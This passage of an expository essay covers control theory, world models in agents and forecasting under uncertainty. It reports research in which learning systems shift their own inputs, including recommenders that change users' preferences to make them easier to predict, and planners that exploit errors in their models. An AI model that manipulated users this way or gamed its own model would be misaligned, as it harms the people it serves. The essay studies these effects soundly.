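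If that ratio were always one half, a single word, "sail" or "wait", would be enough. But if the ratio can take any value, the note has to distinguish between any two chances of a storm, even 30% and 31%, because the right decision differs when the ratio lies between them. The shortest note that works for every ratio therefore gives only the probability of a storm, which is a forecast.

This result holds only if decisions are optimal, information arrives in stages, storing it carries a penalty, and later information can present a wide enough range of decisions. A thermostat faces the same decision every minute, so the result gives no reason to expect it to contain a forecast. Even when the result holds, the shortest sufficient note leaves out the height of the tide if no possible order would make it matter. The forecast therefore covers only events that could matter to some possible order,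 including an unfamiliar one.

### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, proved a stricter result for linear systems. To remove a persistent disturbance completely, and to keep doing so when the controlled system's characteristics change slightly, a controller must use feedback from the regulated variable and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

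Suppose a steady wind moves a position by 1 unit at every step. A controller that pushes back by half the deviation it observes comes to rest 2 units off target, because only there does its push equal the wind's. Now give it a running total. At every step it adds a tenth of the deviation to the total, and it pushes back by the total as well as by half the deviation:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5\,x_t - v_t + 1, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,x_t$$

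The total $v$ can stop changing only when the deviation $x$ is zero. $v$ settles at 1, the strength of the wind, and the position settles on target.

Unlike the helmsman's list, the running total provides a forecast. It holds an estimate of the disturbance, and its update rule amounts to predicting that tomorrow's wind will equal today's. That prediction fails when the wind isn't constant. If the wind's push grows by 0.1 at every step, the same controller stays 1 unit off target for as long as the growth lasts. To cancel a tide, the controller would need an internal oscillation with the tide's period.

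The principle concerns the source of the disturbance, whereas Conant and Ashby's mapping concerns responses to the system's states. It covers a steady wind of any strength, including strengths the controller has never encountered, but not winds of any other form. When disturbances follow no pattern, as in the random walk, the controller has no process to copy.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) showed that when a system runs without outside input and such an internal model exists, one can also interpret the system as updating beliefs about hidden quantities by Bayes' rule.

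### What robust agents must know

Machine-learning researchers have asked the same question about agents that cope with many tasks. They use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to generative video models, learned simulators and several other things. In the theorems here, it means a set of probabilities from which one could calculate what follows from an action or a change in the environment.

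In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) judged an agent's competence by its robustness. Their agent makes a decision from partial observations, as a doctor does when judging which patients are at risk. Someone alters the environment, for example by forcing a variable to a value or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent decides optimally under all mixtures of such local changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that influences its payoff, except in a few finely tuned environments. If its payoff falls slightly short of the best possible, its decisions still yield an approximate model, with an error roughly proportional to the shortfall.

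The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent earns a payoff for guessing correctly whether a patient is ill, and an examiner wants to find the probability of illness, $p$, that its policy reflects. The examiner tells the agent that the patient has been left alone with probability $q$ and cured with probability $1-q$. The chance of illness is now $qp$, and the best guess switches from "ill" to "healthy" when $qp$ falls below one half. If the agent switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8. Repeating this after changes to other variables reveals how those variables affect the illness, and eventually which variables cause which others.

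Such a model can be used to calculate good decisions for any other payoff that depends on the same variables, even in tasks the agent has never attempted. It doesn't extend to environments with new variables, which Richens and Everitt don't consider. The premise is also very demanding, because the agent must already handle changes to every variable in the environment. They expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less.

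The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it applies to diagnosis but not to control. Richens and Everitt think this assumption mainly simplifies the proof and expect to be able to drop it.

### What agents with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents that do steer. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state exactly, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one", with up to $n$ stages. It counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that one can then recover the probability $P$ of any transition from the agent's choices, with an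 error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method again uses either-or questions. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The examiner offers the agent a choice between two goals for 100 pulls of the lever: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. The agent must commit to one goal with its first action. A competent agent chooses "more" when $k$ is 10 and "at most" when $k$ is 50. It switches when $k$ is near 30, so the examiner can estimate the probability without access to the agent's workings.

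The error can be much larger relative to an event's probability when the event is rare. With goals of 101 stages and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 30% is at most about 7 percentage points. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, like the boiler failure in the first section, the bound is 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard while its policy is consistent with the failure never happening. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents that are imperfect or have a limited horizon need not learn rare transitions. A forecaster who relied on the extracted model could make small errors in typical cases and still miss extreme events.

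Richens and colleagues proved that the behavior of even an optimal agent that aims only at the next state need not reveal any bound on a transition probability. The need for a world model comes from goals with several stages. This fits the random walk, where the controller only had to correct the present deviation.

In an experiment, they trained agents on random wandering through an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its average error shrank roughly as the inverse square root of the goal depth, as the bound would suggest. So the result appears to hold even when agents fail at some goals, at least in a small environment.

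*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaced the worst case with good average performance and found that agents with only a partial view of their environment also need a memory resembling beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. Oddly, even if every state looks the same to the agent, the theorem still implies that it knows the transitions.

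Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Since nothing penalises delay, the agent can pursue the goals by moving at random after its first choice, and only that choice requires knowledge. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Real controllers are closer to this second case, and Cifuentes leaves open how much one could recover from them.

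*World Models in Pieces* (2026) questions the premise that any agent is competent everywhere. An agent in an environment much larger than itself is competent only in parts of it, and needs an accurate model only of the transitions that matter for the goals it can achieve. Its behaviour constrains the model less for other transitions, and the probabilities recovered from that behaviour may be wrong.

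All of these proofs assume an agent that already does well across a stated set of situations, and derive a model of those situations from its competence. That model may also work for new goals in the same environment. If the environment's probabilities change, however, the theorems do not apply until the agent has become competent again. They are therefore not evidence that a capable controller can predict what will happen in an unfamiliar environment.

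These results also show that the policy contains the information, but not that the controller can use it. Someone who examined the policy for long enough could extract a forecast that no part of the controller computes. Richens and colleagues say their proof does not show whether the agent plans with the model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

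In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) sought a theorem covering every regulator, including simple robots that seem to manage without a model. They start with a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one non-empty region, which they call a regulating set, that the combined system never leaves once inside.

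The agent's "beliefs" follow directly from that set. For each internal state $x$ of the agent, the belief is the list of environment states $y$ that can accompany it in the regulating set $R$:

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}$$

If a thermostat's "boiler on" state occurs in the regulating set only when the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, an observer can interpret that state as the belief that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues proved that every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs that change with each sensor reading as a careful but possibly forgetful reasoner's would. They also proved that, under this interpretation, the regulator always acts so that, by its own beliefs, it will stay in the good set.

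They acknowledge that these beliefs can contain very little information. A doorstop has one internal state, so it has a single, unchanging belief that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set and will remain there. The theorem also covers a detective who rules out one suspect after another, whose beliefs would carry real information. The beliefs in the theorem are lists of possibilities without probabilities, and they depend partly on the observer, who chooses the good set and the regulating set.

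The guarantee does not extend to situations the agent has not mastered, because it applies only inside the regulating set. If someone opens a window in midwinter and moves the room outside that set, the regulation may fail and the beliefs may be false. Every good regulator has one policy-conditional forecast, which is that the outcome will stay acceptable if the system starts in the regulating set and the regulator keeps working. This forecast is valuable to anyone who cares only about the regulated variable, but it may contain no information about anything else.

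### Agents that act to avoid surprise

In the theorems, predictability is a by-product of doing a task well. One can also make it the task. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *SMiRL: Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning in Unstable Environments*, trained agents by trial and error with a reward for reaching states similar to those they had already visited. The agent keeps a running estimate $p_\theta$ of how often each state has occurred in the current episode, and its reward for arriving in state $s_t$ is

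$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

Their version of the game Tetris used a board 4 squares wide and 10 high, pieces of three squares and episodes of 100 moves. The estimate treated each square separately. If a square had been empty 90% of the time, finding it empty would count as 0.15 bits of surprise and finding it full as 3.3 bits. A rising stack keeps producing boards that the agent has not seen, while clearing rows keeps the board familiar. The agents learned to clear rows without receiving the game's score. Others learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling and to escape enemies in a maze.

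The method depends on the fact that all of these environments become disordered if the agent does nothing. In an environment where nothing happens, the agent can avoid surprise just by standing still. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes an agent that learns whether to reduce surprise or seek it, depending on which gives it more control over the entropy of its environment.

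SMiRL rewards an agent for staying within a narrow range of states, which is Ashby's kind of regulation, and not for good forecasting as such. It would penalise a commuter on a perfectly punctual train for passing through many different places, even though she could foresee all of them. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) used a measure that would not penalise this variety. Its agent predicts a compressed version of its next observation from the previous one and its action, and is penalised for every bit of information it needs from the real observation to correct that prediction. The agent can reduce the penalty by learning a better model or by staying where its model is already good.

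With the same budget of bits, their agents earned up to five times the reward of agents trained with a standard compression method. They also coped better with missing observations, since they could continue for a while on their own predictions. But an agent that avoids states where its model is inaccurate also collects little data about them. Its forecast error is low because of where it goes, and might not stay low if something forced it to go elsewhere.

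### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to keep their sensations unsurprising. Active inference, the theory of behaviour built on that principle, treats perception and action as two ways of making sensations and expectations match. One objection to the principle is that a creature aiming to avoid surprise ought to find a dark, silent room and stay there.

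*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) gives the standard reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. A creature that evolved to eat, move and meet others expects to do these things, so it would find staying in a dark room very surprising. Suppose an animal's built-in model gives a 99% chance of food on any day. The animal's surprise is then 0.014 bits on a day with food and 6.6 bits on a day without, so leaving the room to forage reduces its surprise.

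Friston's reply works only if the built-in model stays fixed. An animal that revised its model every evening would soon expect hunger and would sit in the dark until it starved. The reply does not apply to a SMiRL agent, which revises its model within a single episode, so the agent would have no reason to leave a safe, empty room.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, objected that this reply is too easy, because a theory that can add whatever expectation fits the behaviour redescribes a desire as a prediction without explaining it. The food example supports their objection. The 99% is a target expressed as a probability. It does not measure how often the animal has found food, and it would work just as well in a famine. An agent that minimises surprise relative to a target is a controller, with the same need for forecasts as any other controller.

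Another reply is that agents look for information now because it reduces their uncertainty later. Active inference usually expresses this through expected free energy, which favours actions that are likely to be informative. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021) found that the natural extension of free energy into the future discourages exploration, so curiosity has to come from the choice of objective rather than from the basic principle. Agents with such an objective can work well. For example, the agent in *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) learned simple video games within 10,000 steps. Its success supports combining goals with curiosity, but it doesn't show that avoiding surprise is sufficient on its own.

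### Predictors that change what they predict

A system built only to forecast can also lower its error by acting, if its forecasts affect what it forecasts. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean the change an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, and studied when a learning system would exploit this influence without being asked to. The machine-learning field of performative prediction studies more generally how predictions change the data they are meant to predict.

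An ordinary learning algorithm adjusts its predictions to fit the data it has just received. It may accidentally change its future data, but it doesn't favour changes that make that data easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worse ones with copies of the better ones. A learner whose predictions happened to move its users towards more predictable habits scored better and was copied. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong versions of this outer loop improved performance by shifting the users.

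They also designed a simple test. At every step, the learner chooses between an action that gives more reward now and one that gives less now but improves its situation at the next step. A system meant to maximize only its immediate reward should always choose the first action. If it chooses the second, it is exploiting its influence. Systems with an outer loop sometimes failed, as did Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. Both passed once the experimenters kept moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer benefited from improving its surroundings.

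### Do recommender systems make people more predictable?

In the best-known claim of this kind about a real technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm rewarded for clicks will learn to change its users' preferences to make the users more predictable. He also argued that people with more extreme political views may be easier to predict.

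Simulations support the claim about incentives. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period have a direct incentive to change users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and it shows such shifts in simulated users. However, the experimenters had to specify how the simulated users respond to content, and it is disputed whether real preferences change that much.

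Data from real services are mixed. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) found that listening driven by recommendations was less diverse than listening users chose for themselves, and that users whose listening became more diverse had moved away from recommendations. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) found that the range of films a rating site recommended to its users narrowed slightly over time, but that narrowing was smaller among users who took the recommendations. Both studies are observational, so people who follow recommendations may already have differed from the others.

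Randomised experiments deal with that problem, but most of them measure political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not change significantly. Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). Deliberately slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions.

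*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed how much hostile political content appeared in people's feeds on X for ten days. Feelings towards the opposing party moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that feeds can change attitudes somewhat, but not that an algorithm optimized for clicks changes them in ways that lead to more clicks, or that the change lasts for years.

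These outcomes are separate from predictability, since a person can become more extreme without becoming easier to predict, or become much easier to predict while keeping the same opinions. Her clicks could become easier to predict simply because the system controls which videos she sees. A choice among a million videos can have up to 20 bits of entropy, while a choice among ten has at most 3.3. The system predicts her better because it has removed most of the alternatives, much as a thermostat makes a room's temperature easier to predict by keeping it within a narrow range.

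Testing Russell's claim would require randomly assigning people to different recommenders for a long time, then letting them all choose from the same unfiltered catalogue. A forecaster with equal data on everyone would try to predict their choices. If people who had used the click-maximising recommender were still easier to predict, the recommender would have changed them, whereas if the difference disappeared, it would only have restricted what they could choose.

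## Actions with uncertain effects and untried situations

The controller that cancelled the random walk knew exactly what each push would do. Touchette and Lloyd allowed for an actuator that misfires, but their bound does not require the noise to depend on how hard the controller pushes, as it often does. For example, if a doctor is unsure how strongly a patient responds to a drug, the error in the predicted effect can grow with the dose.

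### Why the best action stops short of the target

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked what the best economic policy is when the response to it is uncertain. Suppose an outcome stands at 0, the target is 10, and an action of size $u$ moves the outcome by $bu$ plus some background noise $\varepsilon$. The effect per unit, $b$, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and it is independent of the noise. The expected squared miss is then

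$$\mathrm{E}\big[(bu+\varepsilon-10)^2\big] = (u-10)^2 + 0.25\,u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the average outcome and the target. The second is the variance that the action adds, which grows with the square of $u$. The third is background noise, which does not depend on $u$, so the table leaves it out.

| Action | Average distance from target | Forecast error added by the action | Expected squared miss |
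|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 31.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

Setting the derivative $2(u-10) + 0.5u$ to zero gives the best action, which is 8. Going from 9 to 10 would reduce the first term by only 1, but would add 4.75 to the variance. In general, for a target $T$ and an effect with mean $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, the best action is

$$u^* = \frac{\bar b\,T}{\bar b^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

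If the background noise were the only uncertainty, the best action would be the full 10, however large the noise. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* notes that academic studies often have policymakers act as if they were certain, which assumes they face only one particular form of uncertainty.

The third column of the table shows that the outcome is easiest to forecast when the controller does nothing. This is compatible with the earlier finding that feedback removes uncertainty, because the two results apply at different times. Control reduces the uncertainty from disturbances that have not yet happened, but it adds uncertainty once a disturbance has been seen, because the effect of the correction is itself uncertain. Suppose a disturbance moves the outcome 10 units above or below the target with equal probability. The controller sees the disturbance and corrects 80%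 of it on average, with a typical error of 4 units. Before the disturbance, a forecaster's typical error is 10 units without control and 4.5 with it. After she has seen the disturbance, her typical error is 0 without control and 4 with it.

Central bankers took up Brainard's argument because they know only roughly how much a rise in interest rates lowers inflation. The Banque de France quotes Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, on the same idea: "in a dark room you move with tiny steps." *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, simulated the same economic shock a thousand times, varying how strongly policy affected the economy. Two periods after the shock, outcomes under the cautious policy were slightly off target on average, but they varied less than under a policy that ignored the uncertainty.

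### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

The conclusion can reverse if the controller is sure of its action but unsure how long a deviation would last without it. Suppose inflation is 10 units above target, and a fraction $\rho$ of each year's deviation survives into the next. The central bank thinks $\rho$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. It can act once, lowering next year's deviation by exactly $u$. After that, each year's squared deviation is $\rho^2$ times the previous one, so the squared deviations add up to

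$$\frac{(10\rho-u)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

A bank that assumed the average persistence of 0.5 would choose an action of 5, and next year's inflation would then be 4 units too high or 4 units too low. It would be too high only if persistence were 0.9, so the miss would fade slowly, and the squared misses over time would add up to 84. If inflation were too low, the miss would fade quickly, and the squares would add up to 16. The best action is therefore about 7.7, which reduces the expected sum of squared misses from 50 to 27.

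The stronger action also makes inflation easier to forecast. Two years ahead, the typical forecast error is 4.0 if the bank does nothing, 2.0 if it chooses 5 and 0.9 if it chooses 7.7. In Brainard's case, the action's effect is uncertain, so acting adds uncertainty to the outcome. Here the uncertainty is about how the deviation would develop by itself, so making the deviation smaller reduces the forecast error.

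*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to a 1979 analysis by Craine. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found the same exception in a dynamic model of the economy, but uncertainty about the model's other parameters still favoured caution. When both kinds of uncertainty are present, theory alone cannot determine which effect is stronger. The Reserve Bank of Australia's paper adds that Brainard's result holds only if the effect of policy is independent of everything else that moves the outcome, which is not the case in models with persistence.

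The Banque de France lists two further exceptions. Giannoni (2002) ranked policies by their worst possible result instead of their average result, and found that aggressive policies did best. Dupraz and colleagues (2023) found that caution can be self-defeating if firms foresee it and raise their prices.

### The uncertainty threshold

Brainard's controller acts once. In a system that amplifies its own deviations, the uncertainty that one action adds becomes part of the next deviation, which then needs a further action. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed that with too much randomness, the problem of controlling such a system indefinitely has no solution. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, give the condition for a single variable. Let the deviation from target follow

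$$x_{t+1} = a_t x_t + b_t u_t + w_t$$

where $a_t$ is the factor by which a deviation grows, $b_t$ is the effect of a unit push and $w_t$ is background noise. Both $a_t$ and $b_t$ take fresh random values at every step. The controller sees $x_t$ exactly, but has to choose its push before it learns those values. If it pushes back in proportion to the deviation, $u_t = -g x_t$, the mean squared deviation follows

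$$\mathrm{E}[x_{t+1}^2] = \mathrm{E}[(a-bg)^2]\;\mathrm{E}[x_t^2] + \sigma_w^2$$

Expanding the multiplier gives $\mathrm{E}[a^2] - 2g\,\mathrm{E}[ab] + g^2\,\mathrm{E}[b^2]$. This is smallest at $g = \mathrm{E}[ab]/\mathrm{E}[b^2]$, where it equals

$$m = \mathrm{E}[a^2] - \frac{(\mathrm{E}[ab])^2}{\mathrm{E}[b^2]}$$

If $m$ is below 1, the mean squared deviation settles at $\sigma_w^2/(1-m)$. If $m$ is 1 or more, it grows without limit. No other policy can prevent this, because this $g$ already gives the smallest expected square at the next step, whatever the current deviation. When $a$ and $b$ are independent, the formula separates the two sources of randomness:

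$$m = \sigma_a^2 + \bar a^2\,\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\bar b^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

If a deviation doubles at every step ($\bar a = 2$, $\sigma_a = 0$) and the push has Brainard's uncertain effect, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, then $m = 4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. With noise of standard deviation 1, the typical deviation settles at 2.2. The best push is again 80% of the one that would cancel the deviation on average. If the growth factor also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.5, $m$ rises by 0.25 to 1.05, and the mean squared deviation grows by at least 5% per step under every policy. If the growth factor had a standard deviation of 1 or more, even a perfectly reliable push would not stop the mean squared deviation from growing.

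The perfect sensor easily meets the data-rate theorem's requirement, but the controller cannot predict the effect of its next push just from seeing the present state.

A system can be near its target most of the time even if its mean square deviation has no limit. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) extends the threshold to other standards of stability, including weaker ones that give less weight to rare, enormous deviations. Suppose that a deviation doubles at every step, and that each push either cancels it completely or, 30% of the time, does nothing. Then $m = 4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, which is above the threshold, but 70% of the time the last push worked and only the latest noise remains. About six times in a million, the last ten pushes have all failed, and the deviation is roughly a thousand times as large as a single disturbance. Each further failure in a row multiplies the squared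 deviation by 4 and its probability by 0.3, so the rare cases dominate the average. Someone who forecasts "on target" at every step would usually be nearly right, but there would be no limit to how large her rare errors could be.

Ku and colleagues showed that if a controller discounts the future, giving each period's loss $\alpha$ times the weight of the previous period's, an optimal policy with a finite expected discounted loss exists whenever $m$ is below $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ that limit is about 1.11, so the system with $m = 1.05$ has an optimal policy, even though its mean squared deviation grows forever under that policy.

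### An unknown system that stays the same

Under the threshold principle, experience is no help in forecasting the next effect, because the effects change at random. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied a system that is unknown but fixed, so the controller can learn about it:

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t) + u_t + w_{t+1}$$

Xie and Guo studied a controller that knows the effect of its action $u_t$ but not $f$, the rule by which the output would change without that action. The noise $w$ is bounded. $L$ measures the uncertainty about $f$ and is roughly the steepest slope $f$ can have over long distances. They proved that when $L$ is below $3/2+\sqrt2$, about 2.91, a single feedback policy keeps the output bounded for every such $f$. When $L$ is at or above that value, every policy fails to keep the output bounded for some $f$.

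The policy estimates $f$ at the current output from what happened at the nearest past output. It steers the output toward the target if that estimate is good enough, and otherwise toward the middle of the range of past outputs, where the next estimate is likely to be better.

A short calculation shows how this can fail. Ignore the noise, and suppose the latest output went a distance $d$ beyond the earlier range, which is now $R$ wide. The estimate can then be wrong by $Ld$. Aiming at the middle, the controller may overshoot the edge by up to $Ld - R/2$. Start with $R = 2$ and $d = 1$. If $L$ is 2, the next overshoots are at most 1 and then 0.5, after which the output must land in familiar territory. If $L$ is 3, they can be 2, 4 and 8, so the range doubles each time and the controller never catches up. In general the width can follow

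$$R_{n+1} = \left(L+\tfrac12\right)R_n - L\,R_{n-1}$$

which allows endless growth once $(L+\tfrac12)^2 \ge 4L$ with $L$ above 1. This first happens at $L = 3/2+\sqrt2$. In a steep enough system, each attempt to return can take the controller further from its data.

This limit is a worst case over all possible $f$, and many steep systems would be manageable. Prior knowledge also raises the limit. Xie and Guo give the example of a symmetric $f$, where seeing what follows one output also reveals what follows its mirror image. Zhang and Guo, in *A limit to the capability of feedback*, found a similar limit in systems whose next output depends on several earlier ones.

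### States the controller could not reach before

In Xie and Guo's model, the system moves the controller into situations it hasn't encountered. A controller can also enter such situations by choice, and a stronger one can go further. Suppose a controller has tried 25 actions, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each result included noise that also had a standard deviation of 1. If it fits a straight line to the results, its estimate of the effect per unit of action has a standard error of 0.2. For an action of 2, this contributes 0.4 to the forecast error, which the noise mostly hides. If a stronger actuator then lets the controller take an action of 20, the same uncertainty about the slope contributes 4.

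This is Brainard's variance term again, and it assumes that the relation stays linear. If the relation bends between 2 and 20, the controller cannot detect this from the 25 trials. The model is as accurate as before over its old range, but the controller can now act outside that range.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing among actions can add a further error, even if no single forecast is biased. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so on average the chosen option turns out worse than estimated.

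Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation error in their paper, give figures for this effect with three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are really equal, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values lie 1 apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average shortfall is 0.54. If they lie 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The shortfall grows with the number of options, reaching about 2.0 with 30 equal options and about 3.2 with a thousand. A controller that gains many new options of similar value will therefore overestimate its results more, even if it forecasts each option as accurately as before.

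*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, points out that the decision itself may still be sound even though the estimate of its value is wrong. The bias is also predictable, so a careful forecaster can remove it. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and moving unreliable estimates further.

Correcting estimates for prior expectations can change which plan is chosen, as well as the forecast. Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth about 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A familiar plan has an estimated value of 8 with a standard error of 1, and an untried plan has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 3. Bayes' rule reduces the first estimate to 7.4 and the second to 6.5, so the familiar plan now ranks higher. The correction depends on how accurate the prior expectations are, and they are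 least reliable for plans unlike any tried before.

### Plans that exploit errors in a model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment from data and then searches for plans that do well in that model, sometimes among thousands of candidates. The model's errors are largest where data are scarce. The agent can find transitions that the model gets wrong and use them to obtain high predicted returns that the real environment does not deliver, which *RENEW* (2026) calls "model exploitation". Offline reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to this because the agent learns from a fixed set of past data and cannot test its plans in the real environment.

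A model can be accurate on average and still mislead a planner. For example, a map of a maze might be right about 999 walls but show a door in the thousandth where there is none. Someone who wanders at random will rarely notice the mistake, but a planner looking for the shortest route will choose that door whenever it seems to offer a short cut. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general version of this, in which a model with low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order, so a planner may choose a worse policy rather than just expect too much from a good one.

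Planning also changes which states the model has to predict. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes models trained on expert behaviour and then used by a planner that isn't constrained to act like an expert. The planner's actions take the model into states that were rare or absent in training. Even small errors in these states accumulate as the plan gets longer.

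Measurements on recent systems are mixed. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the returns that several planners predicted with the returns they received. Every planner's predictions were too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 for plans of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 for plans of 30 steps. The comparison between horizons is loose because the paper pooled different sets of models for them. Much of the overestimation was to be expected, because the method of estimating long-run value leans towards favourable outcomes. The planner that relied only on the model's gradients, which might be expected to find the model's errors most easily, overestimated the most at 20 and 30 steps, though by a small margin. A planner that combined gradients with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did.

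*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in a task where an agent swings up a jointed pendulum. It suggests that this is because the agent plans only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step. Its models of other tasks may be less accurate, so the result shows that a planner can avoid exploiting errors in its model but doesn't show that such exploitation is rare.

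Most remedies make the agent more cautious about relying on its model. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several from around 2020. MOReL discourages policies from entering regions where the model is uncertain, and MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. Too much caution can instead make the forecasts too low. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) reports that RAMBO, a method that trains the model to be pessimistic, can severely underestimate values after slight changes to its settings. The paper's own method lets the designer adjust the degree of pessimism.

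*CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the model mainly to evaluate plans that come from elsewhere, and allows only short corrections to them. This change to the search improved control without changing the model, which suggests that the problem comes partly from how hard the planner searches, as expected from the optimiser's curse.

### Staying close, small steps and experiments

A controller that gains power can still stay in familiar states, approach unfamiliar ones gradually, or run experiments before relying on its model. If these precautions work, its greater power need not make its environment less predictable.

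Staying in familiar states works as long as the controller's goals lie there and it is able to stay. A controller with data only up to 2 can't reach a target of 10 without leaving them, and disturbances can also push it out. Xie and Guo's policy steers back towards states it has data on whenever its estimates are uncertain, but this fails if the system is steep enough.

Small steps limit the damage from each surprise, but they also provide less information. Suppose an action has an effect of 1 per unit and each observation has noise of standard deviation 1. Distinguishing the effect of a full unit from zero by two standard errors takes 4 observations, while a step of a tenth of a unit takes 400. The safety of small steps also depends on effects appearing promptly. If effects take ten periods to appear, a controller that steps every period has taken nine more steps before it sees the result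 of the first. A small step can also cause a large change if it crosses a threshold, which is a serious problem when the change is irreversible.

Experiments help most when an action's effects stay the same. In Brainard's example, suppose $b$ is unknown but fixed and there is no background noise. The controller tries 8, sees a result of 6, and concludes that $b$ is 0.75. Next time it chooses 13.3 and hits the target, so the uncertainty that called for caution lasts only one period. Under the threshold principle, where $b$ changes at every step, the same experiment would not help with the next choice. Real economies fall somewhere between these cases. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's paper, more data may sharpen the estimates, but the quantities themselves often shift in the meantime. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* gives the central bank a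 motive to experiment in order to learn, and finds that the best policy is usually still more cautious than one that ignores the uncertainty.

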